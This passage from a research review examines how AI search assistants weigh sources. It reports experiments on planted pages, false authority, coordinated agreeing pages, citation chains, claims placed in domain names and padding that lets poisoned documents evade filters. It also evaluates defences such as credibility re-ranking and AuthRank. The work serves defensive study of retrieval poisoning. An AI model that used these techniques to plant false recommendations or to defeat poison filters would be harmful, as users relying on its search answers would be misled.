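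Li and colleagues applied 2025 labels to every year, which affects the figures because the monitoring project that supplied the labels had just reclassified the American agency behind Voice of America and Radio Free Europe as state-controlled. With 2022 labels, the controlled share still rises over time, from 33% to 82%. The reclassification also shows a practical problem with blocking by category, since a rule against controlled media would now exclude Voice of America along with RT. The researchers don't judge whether any outlet's reports are true.

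Blocking state media would remove a sizeable share of the text in languages that have little of it online. State media supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones, and state-controlled outlets produced nearly 60% of the state-media pages in each language. Blocking only the controlled outlets would still remove about a tenth of all the Uyghur text. State media also supplied more than 6% of the pages in Māori and Scottish Gaelic, but all of those came from independent public broadcasters. A filter that blocked all state-funded media would therefore remove some of the best text available in those two languages.

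A developer could instead compare the text with known state media articles, as Waight and colleagues did. Deleting every match would remove 1.64% of the documents in the Chinese collection, far fewer than blocking all the news and government sites would, and would also remove the copies on company websites. But it would also remove pages that quote official statements to criticise them, and nearly a quarter of all the pages that mention some political terms. Someone would have to collect the state media articles first, and the comparison would still miss articles that had been thoroughly rewritten.

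Neither kind of filter can replace articles that censorship prevented people from publishing. *TildeOpen LLM* gives the example of Russia's restrictions on what it calls LGBT propaganda, which the government expanded in 2023. Russians who disagree with the state's position can't safely say so in public, so even personal blogs and small forums are likely to lean towards the official view. Even if a developer removed every state outlet and every copied article, the remaining Russian text on the subject would still be one-sided.

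## Laboratory tests of which sources a model believes when it reads search results

An assistant's web search may return pages that disagree, such as the fake newspaper's article saying the town's reservoir has closed and a council notice saying it hasn't. In most experiments that change only the publisher's name, models favour official-sounding sources. However, anyone can invent an official-sounding name, and an attacker can often do better by publishing several pages that agree.

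### An early test without source names

For *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected web pages that give opposite answers to contentious questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They showed five models, including GPT-4, one paragraph supporting each answer and recorded which paragraph each model's answer agreed with.

A paragraph's relevance to the question influenced models far more than its style. Opening a paragraph with a sentence saying that it was about the question made models give its answer substantially more often. Adding scientific references or rewriting the paragraph in a neutral tone made little difference or made models give its answer less often. Someone planting a false answer could therefore make models more likely to give it just by repeating the likely question on the page.

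The models read each page's text but not its web address or publication date, so the experiment couldn't measure the effect of the publisher's reputation. Later researchers added the publisher's name and kept everything else constant.

### Invented facts from invented sources

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) reports one of the most tightly controlled of these tests, on 13 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. The test used facts about 373 fictional people, buildings, events and other things, so the models couldn't rely on what they had learned in training.

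The researchers made 7,440 pairs of small tables. The tables in each pair differed in only one value, such as a building's capacity, and both values were equally plausible. The researchers then attributed the tables to invented government agencies, newspapers, individuals or social media accounts, and asked the model a multiple-choice question about the disputed value.

They measured preference by how much the probability of an answer changed when they named the sources:

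preference = P(A, sources named) − P(A, no sources named)

Here P(A) is the probability of answer A divided by the combined probability of A and B, which leaves out anything else the model might have written.

For example, suppose table A gives a hall's capacity as 250 and table B gives it as 280. With no sources named, the model gives answer A a probability of 0.48 and answer B 0.32, so P(A) is 0.48/0.80, or 0.60. The researchers then attribute table A to a government agency and table B to a social media account. The probabilities change to 0.63 and 0.21, so P(A) is 0.63/0.84, or 0.75. The preference for the government agency is the increase in P(A), which is 0.15.

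In this example the model already favoured A, perhaps because it came first. Subtracting the starting figure removes most of that effect, and the researchers also repeated every test with the tables in the opposite order. If the probability of 250 rose from 0.40 to 0.51 in that order, the average preference across the two orders would be 13 points.

All 13 models favoured a claim with a named source over one with no source. Overall, they ranked government first, then newspapers, then individuals and social media accounts. Eleven of the models preferred both government and newspapers to either individuals or social media accounts.

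For the reservoir question, these models would tend to favour the council over the fake newspaper, which is the right result. But they would also tend to favour the fake newspaper over the resident who walks past the reservoir every morning. The researchers invented every newspaper in the experiment by putting fictional place names into templates such as "The … Herald", so a name that sounded like a newspaper's was enough to make the models tend to favour a source over an individual.

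All the models also tended to favour newspapers with a higher circulation and social media accounts with more followers. The models could not check these figures, so a fake newspaper could presumably gain an advantage by claiming a high circulation. Most models slightly favoured local newspapers, people with academic titles, women and older people.

If two values are equally plausible and neither has a source, the sensible answer is that nobody can tell which is right. When the researchers offered this answer as a third option, eight of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 10%. Naming the sources usually made little difference to how often models chose it, and 11 models still ranked the source types in the same order as before the option was added.

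The researchers also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the model's answer contradicted the preference it had shown when choosing between facts. A developer therefore can't reliably find out which sources a model favours by asking it.

### What happens when a weak source repeats itself

Repetition overturned the preference for government sources. Schuster and colleagues set one government table against a conflicting claim from social media. When two accounts made the claim in separate tables, the models' preference shifted towards it by an average of 33.9 points. The shift was 30.0 points when the same account's table appeared twice, but only 6.2 points when the table appeared once with both account names above it.

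All the models favoured the social media claim in the first two cases, but still preferred the government's claim in the third. A second copy of the text influenced them much more than a second person making the claim. Repeating a claim with no source was also usually enough to make the models prefer it to a claim with a named source.

This is a serious weakness if it carries over to live search, because a propaganda network can publish the same article on hundreds of sites. Removing duplicates would have solved the problem in this experiment, but Schuster and colleagues think it would be harder with real search results and not always appropriate. For instance, two newspapers that investigated something independently and agree are better evidence than one.

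The researchers tried telling the models to assess each source's credibility and ignore simple repetition. This helped, but in most cases not enough to restore the original ranking. They then tried training. They kept one copy of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, unchanged and trained a second copy to give the same probabilities as the first even when one of the tables appeared twice. The training reduced this quantity:

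loss = 0.2 × D(T(U), S(U)) + 0.8 × D(T(U), S(R))

T is the unchanged model and S is the one in training. U is a prompt without repetition, and R is the same prompt with one table repeated. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The first term preserves the model's ordinary preferences, and the second penalises the model for responding to repetition.

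After this training, and with an added instruction to consider credibility, the effect of repeating an unsourced claim against a government one fell from 45.9 points to 9.6. But the model's preference for the government source over no source when nothing was repeated also fell by more than a quarter, from 29.6 points to 21.5. When the competing claim came from social media accounts, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 points to 7.2, and the small preference for the government source rose from 3.4 to 9.1.

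This training used only newspapers and individuals as sources, so the improvement carried over to types of source that the training didn't include. But the researchers tried the method on only one small model, and they don't know whether it would work with realistic web pages.

### One authoritative page or several that agree

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in a more realistic setting. The models answered 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, such as which password manager to use, and could search several times before answering. The researchers supplied real Google results but replaced some with invented pages recommending a fictional product or service. An attack succeeded if the model's final answer also recommended that product or service.

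In one attack, a single page with false authority took the top position. This page was a study from an invented institution, a Reddit thread by a supposed expert or a blog article by a supposed practitioner. In another, three pages of different kinds, such as a review, a forum post and a news article, took the top three positions and recommended the product without mentioning each other. A third attack combined the two methods, with an authoritative page, a review citing it and a forum post citing both. These are the success rates:

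| Model | One page with false authority | Three pages that agree | Authority with citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.0% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 6.8% | 9.1% | 22.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 9.1% | 2.3% | 29.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 6.8% | 9.1% | 29.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11.4% | 9.1% | 31.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.2% | 27.3% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 13.6% | 29.5% | 40.9% |
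| MiniMax M2.7 | 25.0% | 29.5% | 45.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 22.7% | 34.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.2% | 52.3% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25.0% | 45.5% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 27.3% | 72.7% | 65.9% |
| Average | 14.2% | 24.8% | 37.2% |

In ten of the 13 models, three agreeing pages changed more answers than one authoritative page. The order was reversed for Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but by only three questions and one question respectively, with each question worth 2.3 percentage points. Most of the difference in the averages comes from Google's three Gemini models. Without them, the averages are 11.4% for false authority and 15.2% for agreement.

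The attack using agreeing pages also had three pages, while the one using false authority had only one. To separate the effect of page count from that of page type, Chen and colleagues varied the number of pages in tests with Gemini 3 Flash. One page from the agreeing set succeeded 39% of the time, two 55% and three 77%. Adding copies of the authoritative page made almost no difference. Even when the attacker had only one page, false authority seems to have added little for this model. Moving the three agreeing pages to the middle or bottom of the ten results had no statistically significant effect.

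The finding about copies conflicts with Schuster and colleagues' result. One possible reason is that their models had to choose between two values with almost no other information, while Gemini had other search results and could look for more. The studies also measured different outcomes, and a shift in probability doesn't always change a written recommendation. Neither result is settled for live assistants, since Chen and colleagues tested repetition on only one model.

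The most effective attack on average combined authority with agreement by using a chain of three pages that led back to a single invented authority. The chain was no better evidence than the authority's page alone, yet it was more effective than three independent pages in nine models and equally effective in two. In Kimi K2.6, the chain changed 13 answers, compared with one for the independent pages.

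Some failed attacks still moved the answer noticeably towards the attacker's claim, although it did not recommend the product. This happened in 9.6% of failed attempts with an authoritative page and 8.8% of those with three agreeing pages, so the two methods were about equally effective by this measure.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every attack in the main experiment. It often identified the planted pages as possibly coordinated and based its answer on the other pages. But this caution also led to errors in a separate test, where the researchers asked for add-ons for OpenClaw, a real open-source assistant, without planting any false pages. In eight of ten cases, Claude answered that OpenClaw or such add-ons did not exist. GPT-5.4 mini answered all ten properly, but when the researchers planted three pages about an invented add-on, it gave the command to install that add-on every time.

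The software around a model also affects how often false authority succeeds. When Chen and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Flash inside OpenClaw, the success rate rose by 31.8 percentage points, to about 59%. Running DeepSeek V4 Flash and MiniMax M2.7 inside OpenClaw lowered their rates.

### Preferences among real outlets

Real outlets have reputations that a model may have learned in training. In *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models pairs of news stories that had the same meaning but different outlets' names, and asked which story had higher journalistic standards. The larger models had strong preferences, which were similar across models.

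The researchers then used real articles about 3,855 events from AllSides, a site that collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage of the same news. Each model had to choose one of three articles. Most models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and swapping the outlets' names without changing the articles noticeably changed the choices. Models chose right-leaning articles more often when they appeared under the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Telling the models not to favour any source made little difference and sometimes strengthened the preference.

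These tests measured which article a model would select, so they don't show that it would believe a false claim in that article. An outlet's name is useful evidence about its journalistic standards, so ignoring it would not necessarily be better. Some preferences were sensible. When choosing research papers, models selected those labelled as from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time if the subject was health, but only 19% if it was computer vision.

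In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) took questions that models had answered correctly and added a note that a verified source supported a wrong answer. In seven of the eight models, this changed between 45% and 88% of the correct answers. This tested false claims more directly than Schuster and colleagues' invented facts, which gave the models nothing to check a source against.

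Other results suggest that the effect of prestige depends on the task. Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, found that changing details such as authors, venues and citation counts, while keeping titles and abstracts the same, substantially affected which paper models recommended. Instructions to ignore prestige stopped models from mentioning it much faster than they stopped it from affecting the choice, so someone reading only the explanations would underestimate its influence.

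Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, found that a venue's prestige had almost no effect when they attached citations to individual claims. Adding any citation, real or invented, made seven models' answers less accurate. Prestige may matter more when a model must choose between several papers, because it can break a tie. With a single claim, the model may respond to the presence of a citation regardless of how well known the journal is.

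Models don't always recognise an outlet from its social media handle or web address. GPT-4.1 nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time when Khan and colleagues gave its name, but only 53% when they gave its handle on X. Models usually treat a handle or web address the same as the outlet's name when it resembles that name. The researchers warn that impersonators could exploit this by choosing names that look like a trusted outlet's.

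Khan and colleagues couldn't explain where the preferences came from. Krasheninnikov and colleagues used artificial tags to show that models can learn during training that text with a certain label is reliable. But how often an outlet's name appeared near the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten training collections didn't explain the rankings. Fox News ranked low even though its name appeared near the phrase more often than those of the BBC and CNN, which ranked high.

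### Claims inside domain names

An impersonator can also put a claim about a website's safety in its address. In *ClaimMirage*, Chiba, Nakano and Koide (2026) asked five open-weight models whether misspelt versions of 64 brands' domain names needed a security alert. They added wording such as "not-phishing" or "official" to the names, then compared each result with a name containing neutral wording of the same length, such as "not-archived" or "optional".

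In one setting, denials of risk reduced the share of names that Llama 3.3 70B flagged from 90.2% to 44.8%, even though the prompt gave the brand's real domain for comparison. "Not-impersonating" had by far the largest effect, reducing alerts by 92.2 points, while "not-phishing" reduced them by 16.4 points.

Words that claimed approval, such as "official" and "verified", could have the opposite effect, raising Llama's alerts from 32.3% to 98.0% when the prompt did not include the real domain. Both kinds of claim had almost no effect on Gemma 3 27B when it had the real domain. Rewording the task could also change the size or direction of the effect.

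These results show that a model may treat a website owner's claim as evidence. A developer who wants a model to judge sites by their addresses should give it independent information about who owns each site. The models saw only the names, so the results don't show whether putting "official" in the fake newspaper's address would make its reservoir story more convincing.

### Search ranking, trusted domains and newer models

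Chen and colleagues made sure that each model's first search returned their planted pages, so their success rates apply only to attackers whose pages already appear in the results. Software that ranks pages by credibility before the model reads them could make it harder for an attacker's pages to appear there.

*Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) takes pairs of items from agents' own search results, matches them on how well they meet the user's request, and then swaps the sources' names. This still isolates the effect of the name, but makes the choice more realistic because the items come from real search results.

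*AuthorityBench* (2026) tests whether models recognise the authority of more than 10,000 real domains, but it bases its scores on PageRank, so a model could do well by recognising heavily linked sites, whether or not they are accurate. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) compares models' views of eight news outlets with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, and treats agreement as a match with one professional standard rather than proof that an outlet is trustworthy.

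Several of the models are also old. Schuster and colleagues used models from 2024 and 2025, and Khan and colleagues' OpenAI models were small versions of GPT-4.1. Chen and colleagues used newer ones, but their main experiment included only the two smaller versions of GPT-5.4. The average success rate of their attacks ranged from 0% to 31.4% depending on the model, so a result for one model is a poor guide to its successor.

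Chen and colleagues also excluded attackers who control a trusted domain, such as a government website or Wikipedia. The authoritative pages in their study came from institutions and experts that no model could have learned to trust by name. An attacker who published the same claim on a real institution's website would benefit from that institution's name and search ranking, and might change considerably more answers.

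## Tests of defences that rank retrieved pages by credibility

A developer can rank search results by the credibility of their sources before the model reads them. This ranking follows a rule that the developer can inspect and change, unlike the model's own source preferences. In the main test of this defence, re-ranking prevented only about a sixth of the false recommendations. Stricter defences prevented nearly all of them but also removed most of the legitimate recommendations.

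### A test with invented brands

In *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, Luo and Chen (2026) describe FORGE, a test of whether models recommend brands that don't exist. They wrote questions about 225 kinds of product and service, such as screen protectors and bakeries, and saved ten pages from a real web search for each. In the main test, they replaced the most prominent real brand on each of the first three pages with the same invented one. They left the web addresses, the page order and the rest of the text unchanged.

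They then gave the ten pages to 12 models and counted the attack as successful if the answer contained the invented brand. The brand was in the numbered list of recommendations in 99% of the successful attacks and came first in 57%. With unaltered pages, none of 275 answers contained an invented brand.

With three altered pages, the success rate ranged from 13.3% for Gemini 3 Flash to 73.8% for Ministral 3, a small open-weight model, and averaged 42.7%. Some models also produced made-up reasons to trust the brand. Claude Opus 4.7 described an invented screen protector as frequently recommended in technical communities, although none of the altered pages contained this claim.

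In FORGE, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the invented brand 49.8% of the time. By contrast, the wholly invented pages used by Chen, Ren and colleagues never fooled it in their main experiment, though they often fooled Gemini 3 Flash. One likely reason for the difference is that Luo and Chen changed only a name on a genuine page, which left little for a model to detect. When they replaced entire pages with invented reviews, in a test with fewer products, Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate fell from 47% to 24%, while Gemini 3 Flash's rose from 19% to 56%.

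The main test was in Chinese, and the language may also have affected the results. In a smaller English version, eight of the 12 models stayed within 10 percentage points of their Chinese rates, but Gemini 3 Flash's rate was 38 points higher than in Chinese.

A single altered page had much less effect unless it came first. Luo and Chen tested this on six open-weight models, asking each one 45 questions about digital products. When the altered page came first, the models recommended its brand between 2% and 27% of the time. In lower positions, the average across the six models was only 1% to 4%, although two of them still recommended the brand 11% and 13% of the time when the page was third. Moving a bad page down should therefore help.

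### Who can publish on the first page

Luo and Chen also classified the pages by who can publish on the site. User-generated pages made up 52.4% of first-ranked pages, 25.3% of second-ranked pages and 23.6% of third-ranked pages. For 74% of the questions, at least one of the top three pages was user-generated. These are minimum figures, because the researchers classified 63 domains by hand and counted all others as commercial. An account on a popular forum may therefore be enough to get a false recommendation into first place.

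However, the researchers altered the top three pages regardless of who could publish on them. They classified only about a third of the altered pages as user-generated. The others included pages on news and manufacturers' sites, which outsiders normally can't edit. The success rates therefore apply to an attacker who already controls the top three results, and they don't measure how hard it is to gain that control.

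### What each defence removes and what it costs

Luo and Chen tried four defences against the attack that used three altered pages. They tested the warning and the page-count rule on all 12 models, and the other two defences on the six open-weight models.

| Defence | Effect on invented brands | Real recommendations lost |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the model about unfamiliar brands | Success rate rose from 43% to 53% | Not measured |
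| Keep only brands the model names without searching | Removed 95% | 68% |
| Keep only brands found on at least four of the ten pages | Removed 90% | 63% |
| Put editorial pages first and user-generated pages last | Success rate fell from 50.4% to 42.1% | None discarded |

The warning was an instruction to be sceptical of unfamiliar brands that lacked support from several independent sources, and to rank them lower or leave them out. It made little difference to most of the open-weight models, but the success rate rose by at least 30 percentage points for four of the six closed models. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it rose from 40% to 84%.

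Luo and Chen think the warning makes a model consider a name it would otherwise have ignored. This fits another of their experiments, in which turning off step-by-step reasoning reduced one model's rate from 56.9% to 38.7% and another's from 80.4% to 71.6%. The wording of the warning may also have helped the invented brand, which appeared on three pages and so seemed to have the support of several sources. About half of the real brands that models recommended appeared on fewer than three pages.

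But some of the increase may come from how the answers were scored. An answer counts as a success for the attacker if it contains the invented name, even if the model mentions the brand only to reject it. The researchers checked for such answers in the main test, which had no warning, but not among the answers given after the warning. A model told to leave out unfamiliar brands might well list the ones it left out. The largest increase, 32 points, was for phones and computers, where models tend to know the real brands and could most easily recognise a strange one. The increase is therefore fairly weak evidence that warnings backfire.

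The second defence prompts the model for five brands before it reads any pages, then removes every other brand from its later answer. This excludes almost all invented brands, but also most real ones. The model can then recommend only brands it would have suggested without searching, so the user loses most of the benefit of the search.

The third defence uses agreement between pages. It caught the invented brand because the researchers had altered three pages and the rule required four. When the rule required only three, it caught 2% of invented brands and still discarded 49% of the real recommendations. An attacker who knew the threshold was four could alter a fourth page. Raising the threshold to five would stop that attacker but discard 74% of the real recommendations. The rule discards so many because many honest brands have only a few pages about them in any ten search results.

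Re-ranking keeps all the retrieved pages but puts editorial pages first, then commercial ones, then user-generated ones. Within each group, it keeps the search engine's order. In 1,350 trials, it stopped 219 recommendations of the invented brand but caused 106 new ones.

The new ones probably came from altered pages on editorial and commercial sites. If the first two results are forum posts and the third is an altered magazine article, re-ranking moves the article into first place, where it has the most influence. Re-ranking could therefore make an attack more effective if the attacker can publish on a magazine's site. It might work better than it did in this test if the attacker can post only on forums, because it would never promote the attacker's pages above editorial or commercial ones.

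### Why well-covered facts may be safer

A false recommendation is unusually easy for a model to accept. The question asks for five brands, so the model can include an invented one without rejecting any real one, and no other page contradicts the claim that the invented brand exists. By contrast, a page claiming that Berlin is the capital of France contradicts the model's training and almost every other page on the subject.

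Luo and Chen's results across categories suggest that this background knowledge matters. The attack succeeded 81.7% of the time for restaurants but 22.8% for phones and computers. When they asked six models to name brands without giving them any pages, the models tended to agree more in categories where the attack worked less often (a correlation of −0.65). The attack was also weaker when the real brands stayed on the page. Adding a paragraph about the invented brand succeeded 25% of the time, compared with 38% for replacing the real brand with the invented one, although the added paragraph also mentioned the invented name less often.

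Attacks on well-known facts would therefore probably succeed less often, but FORGE contains no factual questions that could be used to measure the difference. A small town's reservoir is more like a local restaurant than a famous phone, because a model has little prior knowledge of the reservoir or the restaurant.

### Giving each type of source a reliability prior

FORGE's re-ranking uses only the type of site and the search engine's order. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, also take into account how closely each page matches the question. They multiply that match by a reliability prior, a number that states in advance how far to trust a type of source:

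score = similarity × prior

The software converts the question and each document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It compares the lists to get a similarity score, which is 1 for a perfect match. If the model will read five documents, the software selects the 15 most similar, multiplies each similarity score by the document's prior, and keeps the five with the highest results. It starts with more than five because reordering only five documents wouldn't change which ones the model reads.

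The researchers chose the priors by judgement:

| Type of source | Prior |
|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed research | 0.95 |
| Government | 0.90 |
| Established news | 0.75 |
| Organisation's report | 0.70 |
| Blog | 0.50 |
| User-generated | 0.40 |
| Unknown | 0.35 |
| AI-generated | 0.30 |

Suppose someone asks whether the town's reservoir has closed, and the search finds three pages with these invented similarity scores:

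| Page | Similarity | Prior | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake newspaper (unknown) | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.315 |
| Resident's blog | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Council notice (government) | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.54 |

Ranking by similarity alone puts the fake newspaper first and the council notice last. Multiplying each similarity score by the site's prior reverses the order. But if the software mistakes the fake newspaper for established news, its score becomes 0.90 × 0.75, or 0.675, and it returns to first place, so the defence depends on labelling each site correctly.

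An honest site that the software doesn't recognise gets the same penalty as the fake one. Even with a perfect similarity of 1, it scores only 0.35, so it can outrank a government page only if that page's similarity is below 0.39. A page with a similarity that low may hardly be about the question. If the council were wrong and a new local website had the correct information, the model would probably read the council's page first.

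Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tested the method on 120 health documents, including ten they had written to contain misleading or false claims. Over ten questions, the share of the top five documents that were relevant rose from 0.48 to 0.72, but the share that were deliberately false fell only from 0.32 to 0.28. The share of false documents fell for four questions, stayed the same for four and rose for two.

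The researchers defined relevance by topic, so the improvement in relevance does not mean the results were more truthful. The share of false documents may have risen because re-ranking searches a larger pool, where a false document from outside the original top five can overtake an honest one with a lower prior. The researchers used few questions and did no significance test. The small benefit also came under favourable conditions, because they had labelled every false document as user-generated or AI-generated. When they gave false documents more respectable labels, the method was less able to keep them out.

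A developer can also use reliability scores without ranking documents strictly. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) describes a method that samples documents at random, favouring the more reliable ones, and guarantees robustness with high probability.

### Calculating authority from other documents

Jia, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) designed *AuthRank* for threat intelligence (reports about hackers and their methods). These reports often describe something new, so software can't easily check them against known facts. AuthRank calculates a document's authority from its connections to other documents, so nobody has to decide in advance how far to trust each type of source.

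The method adapts PageRank, but these reports rarely link to one another. The software therefore infers the links in these steps:

1. It finds pairs of documents with similar content and asks a language model how far the later one continues the discussion in the earlier one. The model answers with a number from 0 to 1, which becomes the weight of a link from the later document to the earlier one.

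2. It calculates an authority score for each document with this version of PageRank:

   A(d) = 0.15/n + 0.85 × (s₁ × A(d₁) + … + sₘ × A(dₘ))

Here n is the number of documents in the collection, d₁ to dₘ are the documents that link to d, and s₁ to sₘ are the shares of their outgoing link weight that go to d.

3. It reduces the scores of old documents. After a chosen period, a document loses one percentage point of its original score per month.

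4. It gives each author the average score of their earlier documents, and adds the average for a document's authors to the document's own score.

5. It rescales the totals so that the lowest in the collection is 0 and the highest is 1.

For each question, the software selects the passages most similar to it, twice as many as the model will receive, and keeps the half with the highest authority scores. It gives the model these passages and their scores, with an instruction to take the scores into account.

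Jia and colleagues first tested AuthRank on a general question-answering dataset with one to five false documents per question. It improved accuracy by about 10–15% in most cases. The dataset had no authors or dates, so this improvement came from the inferred links alone.

They then built a collection of about 300 excerpts on hacking groups and added ten false passages for each of five questions. For one question, the false passages linked the group Cozy Bear to China instead of Russia. The best correct source, Wikipedia, scored 0.92, while the highest-scoring false passage scored 0.31, and the model answered correctly. It also answered three of the other questions correctly. For the fifth, the search found only false passages, and the model declined to answer.

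In another test, an attacker planned to use a web domain for malware and published a blog post in advance calling the domain harmless. No other document mentioned the domain, so this was a data void. The model repeated the post's claim without AuthRank, but with AuthRank it answered that it didn't know, because the most relevant documents had low authority.

This was a good result, but the method would probably have treated an honest warning the same way. If an unknown researcher had been the first to discover that the domain was dangerous, the report would have had no links from later documents and no earlier work by the researcher to raise its score. Lowering the scores of old documents wouldn't give the new report any authority. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which is serious in their field because the first report of a threat is often the most useful. They didn't measure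 how often AuthRank suppresses honest new reports.

### Attacks on the reputation score

Jia and colleagues assumed that the attacker didn't know about AuthRank. Someone who did know could put a respected author's name on a false report, or write follow-up reports to increase its authority. AuthRank infers links from the text, so the attacker can create them just by publishing, whereas in ordinary PageRank a link from another site usually requires its owner's cooperation.

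Suppose a false report has no incoming links and the attacker publishes ten later reports that link only to it. Under the formula, its authority rises from 0.15/n to about 9.5 times that value, before the adjustments for age and author. That might still be far below a well-known source's authority, but it could be enough in a data void. An attacker could also write a document that appears to have a trusted source's support but changes what that source claimed. Jia and colleagues suggest starting from a small group of verified authors or requiring several authors to agree, but either measure would make it harder for an unknown honest author to be heard.

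Reputation can also come from a source's record. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, simulated a system in which a reviewer checks documents and records each as honest or poisoned. The estimated chance that the source's next document is poisoned is

P = a / (a + b)

where a is the weight of the poisoned documents on its record and b is the weight of the honest ones. Each newly checked document adds 1 to the appropriate total, after the system has reduced the old totals slightly so that recent behaviour counts for more. It reduces the honest total by 2% and the poisoned total by 0.5%. A source with a long clean record therefore has about 50 units of honest evidence, since at that level the 2% reduction cancels out each new document.

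The system treats a source as neutral when P equals the share of documents it expects to be poisoned. If that share is 34.3%, a source with a long clean record can publish 19 poisoned documents in a row before it loses its advantage, even though the reviewer catches every one. By then, a is about 18 and b is about 34. If the expected share is 5%, the source loses its advantage after three poisoned documents.

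An attacker could keep the advantage indefinitely by publishing mostly accurate material and saving false documents for subjects that matter. With the 34.3% setting, Kumar and Sahaym's formula implies that a source stays above neutral in the long run if fewer than about 11.5% of its checked documents are poisoned. These calculations apply to one scoring rule, and a developer could choose a less forgiving one.

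### Why a good ranking may give no usable cut-off

Ranking always puts some page first, so if every retrieved page is false, the model still receives a false page. To exclude pages, the developer needs to set a minimum credibility score.

AuthRank's results show how hard it can be to choose a cut-off score. In the hacking-group tests, the highest-scoring false passage for each question scored between 0.22 and 0.33. In the malware test, the highest-ranked legitimate document scored only 0.21. A cut-off strict enough to exclude all the false passages would have excluded that document too. Because AuthRank rescales its scores to fit the collection, adding or removing a few documents could also change which ones pass.

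Kumar and Sahaym studied the problem in filters that look for poison in a document's text. Researchers often judge such filters by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned document gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay high even when the filter's cut-off score no longer separates poisoned documents from clean ones.

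Suppose poisoned documents score 0.9, clean ones score 0.1, and the filter blocks everything above 0.5. If an attacker edits the poisoned documents so that they score 0.3, the ranking is still perfect, but the filter lets every document through.

A filter that Kumar and Sahaym had trained themselves failed in a similar way. It had learned to treat short length as a sign that a medical document was poisoned, so the researchers padded the poisoned documents to a normal length with ordinary words in random order. AUROC was still 0.953, but at its usual cut-off the filter missed 98.6% of the poison, a failure that the AUROC alone would not have revealed. With a cut-off that blocked 5% of clean documents, it would have missed 32.1%.

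Changing the cut-off can only partly restore detection of poisoned documents. When the researchers padded these documents with normal sentences, setting the cut-off from clean documents' scores reduced the share missed from 98.3% to 75.0%, but it also blocked about 1.5 percentage points more of the clean documents. When they also removed the target question from the poisoned text, the ranking separated poisoned from clean documents about as well as chance, so no cut-off would have helped.

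The failure was partly specific to that filter. Another type of model, trained on the same information, caught all the padded documents until the researchers removed the question as well. The experiments were also small, with 40 test questions per dataset. But RAGuard, a published filter, had a similar weakness. The software for a widely used attack puts the target question at the start of every poisoned passage. When Kumar and Sahaym deleted the question and changed nothing else, the share of poison that their version of RAGuard missed rose from 19.1% to 76.3%. Its AUROC fell from 0.953 to 0.758, so in this case the ranking also got worse.

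Kumar and Sahaym reviewed 21 published evaluations of defences against poisoned search results. At least eight used poison that contained the target question, which may have made the defences look stronger than they are. Twelve didn't report what share of clean documents the defence blocked at the cut-off it used, so readers can't tell whether it recognises poison or just blocks almost everything.

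## Planted pages and propaganda sites in live assistants

In the laboratory tests, researchers gave the model the false pages directly. Someone who wants to mislead a live assistant must first get a page indexed and ranked. On a subject that nobody else has written about, this can take less than a day, even for a personal website with few readers. The evidence is more mixed for subjects that others have written about. Of two audits of Russian propaganda in chatbots from early 2025, one found that 33% of answers repeated false claims and the other found 5%.

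### Hot dogs and Hula-Hoops

In February 2026, Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, tested a tip that anyone could change AI answers by publishing a blog post. He wrote an article titled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal website and ranked himself first, above some invented reporters and some real ones who had agreed to appear. He claimed to have eaten 7.5 hot dogs at the 2026 South Dakota Hot Dog International, which doesn't exist.

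In Scientific American's interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain said that Google and ChatGPT were presenting the ranking as fact within 24 hours. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, his text appeared almost word for word in the Gemini app and in AI Overviews, the summaries Google puts above its search results. Anthropic's Claude didn't repeat the claim, either because it was better at screening out unreliable pages or because it was slower to pick up this one. If it was only slower, the delay would have protected users only until it picked up the page.

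Germain also wrote an article about traffic police who were good at Hula-Hooping. During the interview, the host, Kendra Pierre-Louis, searched Google for the subject. The AI Overview described two officers Germain had made up: a sergeant in Portland who directed traffic with hoops and an officer in Miami who kept three spinning at once.

Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, tried to copy the trick by publishing an article that named her as the hot-dog champion, but the assistant still named Germain. He thinks search engines were more likely to favour his claim by then, because his BBC article had repeated it (while explaining that it was false) and a few blogs had mentioned it. If he is right, a trusted outlet's debunking helped the false claim, much as Newsweek's headline did after the Sutherland Springs shooting. But this is his guess about a single attempt, which may have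 failed just because the answer was already on another page.

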